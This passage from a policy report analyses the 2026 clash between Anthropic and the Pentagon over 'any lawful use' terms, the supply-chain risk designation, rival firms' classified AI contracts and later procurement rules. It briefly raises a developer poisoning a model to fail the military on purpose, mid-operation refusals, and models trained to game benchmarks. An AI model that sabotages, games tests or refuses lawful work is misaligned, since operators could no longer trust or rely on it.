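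The sides exchanged more contract language over the next three days. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"* reported that Michael offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restricted both uses. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported Anthropic's objection that the text included "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei gave the example of a qualification along the lines of "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". If that is a fair description of the draft, only the department could interpret what it was promising.

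On Thursday Amodei rejected the terms, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He offered to help the military move to another supplier if it preferred one. Michael responded on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the military personally.

### Trump's order and the formal designation

Trump announced on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the deadline, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that wanted the military to obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

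Seven months after an order on "woke AI" that mainly concerned race and sex, Trump was using "woke" to describe a supplier that restricted the use of its AI for weapons and surveillance.

Hegseth followed with a post a little over an hour later, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*. He wrote that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", ordered the supply chain risk designation, and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access the following week. The military kept using Claude, including in its first strikes on Iran hours after the ban, as National Review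 noted.

The legal work came after the announcement. Hegseth relied on a 2010 law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress. Department rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

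Michael wrote the analysis, a four-page memo, on Monday 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. The department's acquisition chief and chief information officer jointly recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed it on 3 March. Nothing in the government's record, including Michael's memo, explained which milder measures the department had considered. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) described a separate designation, also dated 3 March, under a different procurement statute. It challenged that designation in another court.

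Michael argued that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain", dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The alleged demand for an approval role referred to the disputed phone call. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle. But Anthropic gave the district court unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach or alter a model once the military has installed it. The more realistic danger was a hidden flaw in a future version, and the department tests each new version before using it.

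On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had already been signed, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that he considered Amodei a saboteur.

The designation was also narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, reported that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects, while Lockheed Martin said it would follow Trump's and the department's direction and look to other suppliers. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's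 products from all their systems. Anthropic sued four days later.

### Threatening both to exclude and to compel

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government used the law during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators, but has rarely used it in such a hostile way against an unwilling company. A senior defense official told Axios that the aim would be to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards.

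Amodei called this threat and the threatened designation "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. An official told Albergotti that the department would do both if Anthropic refused. Axios reported them as alternatives, which would soften the contradiction a little, since Hegseth might have been undecided.

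Critics from both parties thought the designation was the wrong remedy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told the Washington Post that the solution was "to cancel the contract". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, called the designation a misuse of a power meant for technology that adversaries control. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called it "massive overreach". The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out another inconsistency, that Hegseth ordered contractors to drop Anthropic immediately but gave his own department six months.

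Officials came closest to an answer with Michael's account of the weeks after the Venezuela raid. A supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and its unreliability matters more because nobody can replace it. That is a coherent reason to force the supplier to cooperate for a while, or to find substitutes quickly. It also explains the six-month phase-out, since removing Claude overnight would have left troops without a tool they used every day.

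The accusation of sabotage is still unconvincing. On the podcast, Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military on purpose. But under the Defense Production Act, Hegseth would have ordered the same developers to build him a special version of Claude, which nobody who seriously feared poisoning would do.

### Who should set the limits

The department's case rests on democratic control. The armed forces answer to the law and to a president and Congress that Americans elect, and nobody elected Amodei. A vendor that can prohibit a lawful use has some power over military policy, and several vendors with different prohibitions would leave commanders unsure which software they could use for which task. The department said that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview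 with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Jo Ling Kent put the same point to Amodei, saying that Boeing builds military aircraft but does not tell the military what to do with them.

Amodei conceded much of this. He agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said his exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations. He argued that a private company may choose what to sell and that the department was free to buy from a competitor. He thought the Boeing comparison failed because generals understand aircraft, whereas AI is new and changing quickly. As Kent noted, that distinction is shaky because aircraft makers innovate too. Amodei was more convincing when he claimed to know better than a buyer what Claude could do reliably.

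Anthropic's best reply is that, for weapons, "any lawful use" would mostly let the department set its own limits. According to CBS News, the Pentagon's position was that federal law already prevents mass surveillance of Americans, while internal military policies restrict fully autonomous weapons. The department writes those policies and can change them, and Hegseth had just created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. The democratic argument still has some force, because Hegseth, unlike Amodei, serves an elected president.

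Explaining Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons, Amodei told CBS News that nobody has solved the basic unpredictability of AI models, so such a weapon might kill a civilian or a friendly soldier. He also worried that if one person or a small group commanded an army of 10 million drones, no soldiers would be left to exercise judgment or refuse an order. Better models would not remove that problem, and he wanted a public discussion of "who is holding the button and who can say no".

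Michael answered that how much autonomy is acceptable depends on the risk. An interceptor in space, aimed at a missile, endangers few bystanders, and a human operator might be too slow or unable to tell the warhead from a decoy, so insisting on human control could lead to deaths. He also feared that China would field such weapons first. His argument is persuasive for missile defense, where Anthropic had apparently already conceded, but less so for weapons that choose between people on a crowded street. It also assumes that the Pentagon can test LLMs thoroughly, which Kane and Chaudhry doubted.

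Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies could lawfully buy personal data in bulk because the data was of limited use until AI could analyze it. Michael replied that the department was not the FBI and had no business spying on Americans. He also found the objection hypocritical, since AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves: "You guys scrape the internet at mass scale, but I can't do that?" The comparison is limited, since an AI company cannot arrest anyone. It also undercuts Parnell's assurance, as does Michael's complaint on the podcast that Anthropic did not want the department to "bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI, which is close to the practice Amodei had described.

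A better objection is that Congress, not a company, should fix outdated laws. Amodei agreed in principle but said that Congress moves slowly and somebody had to draw a line in the meantime. Kent asked what would happen if AI kept developing too fast for Congress to catch up. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", because the issues were few. That answer is weak, because a company that discovers two such issues this year may discover a third next year, and its temporary limits could last a long time.

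Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in a passage that Albergotti quoted that the real problem was a defense secretary and a startup's chief executive haggling over rules that Congress should have been setting.

### How far the January standard foreshadowed the break

The February ultimatum closely matched the January memo. In January Hegseth demanded models free from usage policy limits on lawful military applications, and in February he demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits. Semafor reported on 16 January that he had Anthropic in mind when he spoke at Starbase. The district court also linked his line about models that "won't allow you to fight wars" to the talks with Anthropic, but it was describing news coverage from the time, so it may not independently confirm Semafor's report.

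Hegseth probably wrote the January standard with the Anthropic dispute in view, which makes it more a result of the dispute than a foreshadowing of it. In the fall, before he issued the memo, the department had told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Michael says the demand grew out of his frustration with exceptions, which would date it somewhat later but still tie it to Anthropic.

A reader of Hegseth's January memo could have predicted that Anthropic might lose its contract, but the rest of the dispute would have been a surprise. Hegseth had given his buyers until 8 July to add the clause, but he set Anthropic a deadline more than four months before that date. The memo did not mention supply-chain risk, the Defense Production Act or a government-wide ban.

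Earlier political quarrels may partly explain that severity. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. The company had hired former Biden officials and backed an AI safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override such state laws. In January Amodei compared selling American AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A person familiar with the military's AI work told the Washington Post that the administration and Republicans wanted "to get rid of Anthropic once and for all". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the clash "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". Trump's use of the phrase "radical left" fits this explanation. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic had been "studiously evenhanded".

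But politics alone cannot explain the timing. The department gave Anthropic a contract in July 2025, when some of these quarrels were already under way, and was still trying to sign a new one in March. If the department had only wanted to get rid of the company, it would not have spent three months exchanging drafts with it.

There is more documentary evidence that anger at Anthropic's public statements was a motive. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael cited the company's conduct in the press. He also told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had leaked the talks to attract both OpenAI's researchers and consumers who disliked Trump. Trump and Hegseth announced their penalties the day after Amodei published his refusal. The district court concluded that retaliation for this speech was a substantial motive. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had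 refused without saying so publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the issue.

The sequence gives the government some support. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, so the statement cannot have prompted the threat, though earlier publicity might have. Newspapers had covered the dispute since January. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against democracies' misuse of AI, followed by an interview with the New York Times on 12 February. In an April order, an appeals court in Washington called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the determination, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

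Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" clause best explains why the talks failed, and the January memo supports this explanation. But the refusal doesn't explain why the government went so far beyond ending a contract. The public quarrel and the older political hostility are more likely explanations for that, and the officials' own language suggests that both played a part.

Hegseth's line about models that "won't allow you to fight wars" does not describe the Claude his forces were using. They had used it in a raid that captured a head of state days before he spoke. They relied on it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and after the ban they used it in a war with Iran, where, Ma reported, AI was helping troops identify potential targets quickly. The kindest interpretation is that Hegseth was objecting to what Anthropic might refuse in later wars, in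 which drone swarms and space-based interceptors might need more autonomy than the company would allow.

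## The terms that other AI developers accepted

While Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions, his department was negotiating with the company's competitors over the same classified networks. xAI signed shortly before the February ultimatum, OpenAI on the day it expired, and Google two months later. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, all for some version of "lawful use". The full contracts are not public.

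### xAI

xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, a defense official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), published on 23 February. The company accepted the "all lawful use" standard and did not respond to requests for comment. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* later described xAI as having signed "without apparent restrictions". The word "apparent" matters, because outsiders have not seen the terms.

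*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's documents include a section on overseeing the system, but xAI's and Google's do not. This is weak evidence that xAI and Google have no such terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

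### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

Semafor reported that OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil, relying on the safeguards built into its models. Terms for classified work took longer to settle. On 23 February, one of Axios' sources said OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". Four days later, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they had reached a deal. According to Lawfare, he later acknowledged that it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

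OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely match Anthropic's exceptions, but OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

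That claim depends mostly on who runs the system. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices, such as drones and other hardware in the field. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around the model, and can update the programs that detect forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and its safety researchers are also involved. The company said it would not supply models with their "guardrails off".

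Tillipman (2026), in a paper from George Washington University's law school, suggested that this control may restrict the military more in practice than the clauses Anthropic had wanted. This is plausible because a filter can stop an officer's request, whereas Anthropic's limits were only contractual.

The technical protections have gaps, however. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on an edge device. That is plausible for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link. But a model on a distant server could also pick targets and send them to weapons elsewhere, and only the filters, the staff and the contract could then prevent this.

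The role of OpenAI's staff is also unclear. A contract amendment dated 27 February, which Biddle obtained, provides for company engineers to help government employees set up and use the system. It also allows the engineers to work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The engineers might notice a forbidden use, but helping people use the software does not make them responsible for looking for one. The amendment's "System Oversight" section may assign that responsibility to someone, but the government blacked out the whole section.

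OpenAI did not identify the legal form of the agreement either. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explained that a supplier's power to restrict use depends on the type of contract and what the parties negotiate. Without that information, it is hard to judge how enforceable the published terms would be.

### The weapons clause and Directive 3000.09

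The published contract lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It rules out using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid the system from directing it. OpenAI's summary of its red line has no such condition.

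The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and the contract cites the version dated 25 January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. For a missile interceptor, the appropriate level might be one officer's decision to switch it on.

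Even a requirement for human approval may provide little oversight. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposal. The group fears that operators will otherwise rubber-stamp these proposals. Five seconds may not prevent this, since operators of Israel's Lavender system spent less than a minute reviewing each AI-generated target and said they added nothing but "a stamp of approval", according to Laperruque's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026).

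The Pentagon can revise the directive without asking Congress. OpenAI said a revision would make no difference because its contract refers to the rules on weapons and surveillance "as they exist today," so the department would have to keep to those standards even if the rules changed.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputed this, arguing from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" in a contract means whatever is lawful when the parties carry it out, not when they sign it. The published text mostly supports that argument. The contract gives a version date for the directive, but only in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The extract OpenAI published has no other clause that fixes the rules in place, though the full contract might.

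The contract adds little to the department's existing obligations on autonomous weapons. OpenAI could enforce those obligations through its filters or by ending the contract after a violation, but the department can loosen the underlying rule.

### Surveillance and commercial data

OpenAI's first surveillance clause had the same weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" and required the department to follow several intelligence laws and orders and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. But the clause didn't close the legal gap that Amodei had described. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that no current law stops agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk and having AI analyze it.

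Such purchases are considered "lawful" partly because the government holds that they are. Laperruque, who also works at the center but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking requires a warrant. The executive branch has never publicly explained how buying similar data fits with that ruling, and no independent court has reviewed the practice. He also noted that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of surveillance law. A promise to obey the law would not have prevented that program while the government's lawyers considered it legal.

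After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added new language, which OpenAI published on 2 March. It forbids intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also "understands" this to forbid deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

These sentences are the best evidence that OpenAI obtained more than a restatement of existing law. If the government may lawfully buy Americans' location data and use it to follow them, a ban on doing so with OpenAI's models prohibits a lawful use. Washington Technology wrote that the published limits were "largely framed by reference to existing legal authorities". That fairly describes the February text but not this addition.

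Laperruque still saw ways around it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" might not cover Americans whose records are bought as part of a larger dataset. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were Americans, the command acquired data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

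The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching it afterward. Under that definition, an analyst could ask OpenAI's model to search a database the department already owned. The definition is hard to reconcile with the new text, which explicitly covers the "use" of purchased data, but the department could still argue for it.

OpenAI also reported that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This could be an important limit, because those agencies do much of the data buying. But the contract language that OpenAI published does not include the affirmation. Laperruque asked what would happen in a task force that included NSA staff, or if the NSA asked another military office to run a search for it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled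 messaging" that week had raised further doubts about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

### Google

Google amended an existing Pentagon contract on 27 April to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Next Web reported that Google confirmed the deal the next day, and that the department would get API access, which lets its own software send requests to the model. The contract's wording is less certain than the deal itself, because it comes from a single anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site.

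As reported, the agreement states that Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said that "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal force, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The wording indicates that Google would not welcome such uses, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to make a decision after a target is identified and before the order to fire.

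Google also gave up more control over its software than OpenAI did. It reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, and the contract denies it "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". That clause matches Hegseth's statement to Amodei in February that no vendor would hold "any veto power". Bullock told Fortune that Google would have to remove a safeguard that blocked a lawful use the government wanted (Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract and that other passages might undermine its assurances.

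Google still restricts what it will build. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The withdrawal does not prevent the Pentagon from using Gemini to help with other weapons projects.

### The eight suppliers announced on 1 May

The War Department announced on 1 May that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX (which had acquired xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

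The arrangements were less complete than the announcement made them sound. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalizing the details, according to a Pentagon spokesperson. The department did not say when their products would be available or what it would pay for them. Oracle (2026) said its agreement was for "lawful use", and Nolan reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's.

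Emil Michael told CNBC that the group included suppliers of open-source AI, proprietary models and cloud infrastructure. Open models could matter more to the January standard than any contract clause, because a military that runs and retrains its own copy of a model does not need the developer to change the safeguards.

| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Classified networks | Wording on lawful use | Limits known publicly |
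|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Reported 23 February | Levels 6 and 7 | "all lawful use" | None |
| OpenAI | 27 February; additions published 2 March | Levels 6 and 7 | "all lawful purposes" | Clauses on weapons and surveillance; cloud only; OpenAI controls the safety stack |
| Google | 27 April | Levels 6 and 7 | "any lawful government purpose" | Statement of intended use, apparently not binding; filters adjustable on request |
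| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Announced 1 May | Levels 6 and 7 | "lawful operational use" | None |

### An example: tracking phones near the border

An invented example shows how the contracts differ. An Army command is responsible for a strip of borderland that the government has declared a National Defense Area. It buys a year of location data on 2 million phones, most of them owned by Americans, in nearby cities. At one reading every ten minutes, the data includes 52,560 readings per phone and about 105 billion in all.

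The command asks an LLM to write programs that work out where each owner sleeps, works and worships. The model then adds purchased web-browsing records and lists 500 people whose movements suggest they might be helping others cross the border illegally. The department's lawyers approve the project because the data is commercially available and the command has to protect the area.

A plain "any lawful use" clause would allow this. Anthropic's exception for mass domestic surveillance would forbid it, regardless of what the lawyers said or how accurate the list was. If the command passed the names to the police, the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in law enforcement, might also apply, but by then the command would already have examined the lives of 2 million people.

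No known term in xAI's agreement would stop the project. Google's contract would discourage it, but going ahead would not breach the contract, and Google might have to adjust a filter that got in the way. OpenAI's February text might have allowed it if the lawyers decided that the monitoring was not "unconstrained" or that purchased data was not "private". The March additions, read most naturally, forbid it because the command would be deliberately using commercial data to track Americans. OpenAI would still have to detect the project and then block it or threaten to end the contract.

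### Employees' objections

OpenAI's deal led to staff protests, customer boycotts and the resignation of at least one senior employee, according to Nolan. Altman apologized for how the company had handled the agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The surveillance additions appeared within days, so the criticism probably helped change the contract.

Google's employees had less success. In February, more than 900 had publicly urged the company to support Anthropic's red lines. On the day Google signed its own agreement, about 600 employees, many from its DeepMind research lab, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the military was using the technology on classified networks and so could not prevent harm.

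Anthropic's experience supports that argument. Biddle reported that Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. Amodei said he did not know.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A colleague who spoke anonymously to Fortune was less worried about immediate use in weapons, since models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, but feared that the contract would set a precedent for more capable systems. The colleague also complained that many employees did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them.

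Google replied that it still supported a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. In a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google described itself as part of "a broad consortium" of suppliers supporting national security.

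That consortium weakened the Google employees' position because the company could point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. In 2018, staff protests had persuaded Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. By 2026, layoffs had made resignation threats less effective, and management had closed many of the internal forums where employees used to organize. About a thousand people had signed the letter by early May, but Google kept the contract.

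### Whether the standard was workable

The January standard was commercially workable. The department had lawful-use agreements with most leading American AI developers less than four months after Hegseth signed his memo, and two months before his deadline for the contract clause. Anthropic's refusal did not lead to a wider boycott.

However, OpenAI's contract does not fully meet the standard. Hegseth had ruled out usage limits on lawful military work, and the contract's ban on tracking Americans with purchased data is such a limit, if OpenAI's interpretation of the ban is correct. OpenAI also controls its own filters, which could block other lawful uses. Hegseth signed Anthropic's formal designation on 3 March, the day after OpenAI published the ban.

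Laperruque found it "perplexing" that the department had accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that some observers guessed OpenAI's were weaker or even toothless. That guess looks largely right for weapons, because OpenAI's clause follows department policy, while Anthropic's exception would have applied regardless of that policy.

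It is less convincing for surveillance, where the main difference may be who has the authority to set the limit. OpenAI's contract describes the limit as something the department itself "understands", and Altman said that the department already reflected the company's principles "in law and policy". Officials could accept such a limit without conceding that a supplier had overruled them. They may also have found the same words easier to accept from OpenAI because of the older political quarrel with Anthropic.

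The department's tolerance for technical safeguards is harder to explain. Semafor suggested that Anthropic could have built its limits into Claude, since the Pentagon did not seem to object to developers doing so. Yet after the Venezuela raid, Michael had said he feared a guardrail or refusal in the middle of an operation. OpenAI's filters make such a failure more likely than Anthropic's purely contractual limits did. The department's request for "minimal refusal rates" suggests that it knew this.

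Google's agreement comes closest to what Hegseth ordered. The Pentagon may have been able to demand more by April because it had other suppliers, or Google may have asked for less than OpenAI did.

The practical effect of OpenAI's protections is still in dispute. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the released papers cast "some doubt on the supposed contractual limits", because the companies had agreed to help develop autonomous systems for the military. OpenAI's spokesman replied that its signed agreement contains all three red lines. The published weapons clause is narrower than that claim suggests, and the blacked-out oversight section might show whether OpenAI can enforce the rest.

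## How the standard entered purchasing rules, March to October 2026

The Pentagon negotiated its lawful-use agreements one company at a time, but in his January memo Hegseth had asked for objectivity benchmarks by 9 April and standard "any lawful use" language for every AI contract by 8 July. No public record shows that his officials finished either. The rules that military buyers received in 2026 came from the White House's older principles on "woke AI" and mostly require suppliers to hand over documents.

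### The objectivity benchmark

The lack of a public record is weak evidence that the CDAO never finished the benchmark. Testers have good reason to keep such a benchmark secret, because a developer who saw the questions could train a model to answer them. The CDAO may have finished the work and shown it only to the department's buyers.

In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon oversees its AI. The review repeats Hegseth's demand for objectivity as "a primary procurement criterion", but its summary of the January strategy does not identify a benchmark buyers could use. GAO also found staffing problems in the responsible AI work of the CDAO, the office responsible for the benchmark.

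Hegseth had also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, but that work was apparently unfinished. Officials told the auditors only that their policy branch "plans to develop new or adjust existing AI policy". GAO still described responsible AI as the department's way of putting its 2020 ethical principles into practice, so Hegseth's new definition had not yet formally replaced the old one.

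### The March request for a testing system

In March the department's Defense Innovation Unit, a Silicon Valley office that buys commercial technology, joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in asking companies for new benchmarks and an "evaluation harness", software that puts different models through the same tests under the same conditions and records the scores. The two offices wanted the harness to work with any supplier's model, on unclassified and classified networks and on computers with no outside connection. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* described the program, which officials named MYSTIC DEPOT.

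The request set out how a company should build a benchmark. To test a model on the staff officer's summary of options for striking an air-defense site, for example, the company would first ask officers what they need from the summary. It would then divide the job into smaller tasks, such as locating the radar in a set of reports and listing the civilian buildings nearby. For each task it would write test inputs and scoring rules and establish a baseline score. It would also have to keep the test up to date and protect it from developers who train a model to pass it, a protection the request called "gaming resistance".

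Officials also wanted the harness to attack models automatically with hostile prompts and to simulate the weak or broken connections that troops have in combat. Experts would compare how well people and the AI each did a task alone with how well they did it together. This comparison would test mission relevance more directly than anything in the January memo.

DefenseScoop mentioned no test of political slant. Officials could add one later, since they wanted a harness that could score any AI system against "government-defined criteria". But companies had until 24 March to respond, 16 days before the objectivity benchmark was due, which left hardly enough time to choose a supplier, let alone build and check a test. If the CDAO met its deadline, it must have found its benchmark somewhere else.

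### The "any lawful use" clause

Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of purchasing, had to deliver the contract language. No standard text is public, nor is any lawful-use amendment to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's rulebook for contracts. Duffey could have sent a clause directly to contracting officers without publishing it.

The wording on lawful use differs among the xAI, OpenAI and Google agreements and the department's May announcement, so the known agreements do not suggest a common text. All of this wording predates the July deadline, so it cannot show whether Duffey standardized the language afterward.

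A formal change to the rulebook within 180 days was probably unrealistic. The House's version of the annual defense bill would create a team to clear a backlog of pending changes and require briefings until the backlog is under 180 days (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). An agency can act faster by issuing a class deviation, which departs from the normal rules for a whole category of contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies can order from, did this for its own AI clause in the fall.

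### The Pentagon guidance of 20 October

On 20 October, John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent new guidance on AI purchases to the military departments, several commands and the defense agencies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that he based it on Trump's order against "woke AI" and on M-26-04, Vought's memo for carrying out that order. Tenaglia reminded buyers that they had to comply with both. In Harper's account, Tenaglia did not cite the January memo or lawful use.

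Tenaglia attached three templates, which follow a purchase from planning to contract:

- a memorandum in which the office that needs the model chooses how much information to demand from vendors;
- standard language for the solicitation, telling vendors which documents they must submit to show that they comply with the principles;
- contract language that buyers can put into the description of the work.

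Vendors presumably still have to supply the four items on Vought's December list, including their usage policy, and buyers can still ask for more. ExecutiveGov noted that OMB advised agencies not to make vendors reveal model weights, so buyers are unlikely to get the access that retired general Jack Shanahan said would allow far more testing.

Tenaglia wrote that components could tailor the templates' language "to fit the specific context and risk level" of each purchase. An Army office buying an assistant to summarize handbooks might ask for little beyond the minimum, while a command that wanted a model to analyze foreign politics might also request the results of bias tests. One attachment requires buyers to obtain enough information to decide whether a model complies, but allows the amount to vary with the contractor's place in the supply chain. A company that resells access to another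 company's model usually knows less about its training than the developer does.

Under this guidance, officials judge a model mainly by its paperwork. As Harper describes it, the guidance doesn't require them to ask the model any questions, although its flexible wording leaves room for a component to add its own tests. Paperwork can reveal a slanted system prompt if the vendor discloses it, but is much less likely to reveal a slant that the developer has hidden or never noticed.

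The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile, had already asked for more in its 8 May acquisition letter on the Unbiased AI Principles. It required validation tests for accuracy and bias before an AI system goes into use, and told contracting officers to include minimum accuracy thresholds and a bias testing plan in their requirements. It also called for independent tests, such as paired prompts and checks on whether a model's answers drift over time. The department made compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so a vendor could lose its contract for breaking the principles.

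Vought had wanted agencies to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March. The Energy Department was two months late, and Tenaglia's templates came more than seven months after the deadline.

The Pentagon's templates may also miss the models that matter most in combat. Vought's memo does not bind national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* pointed out that the memo exempts models an agency acquires under a free, open-source license. Vought asked agencies only to set up procedures for checking those models against the principles. If the templates have the same limits, they do not bind an office that buys a model for a classified network, or a unit that downloads an open model and retrains it.

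### GSA's attempt to write in lawful use

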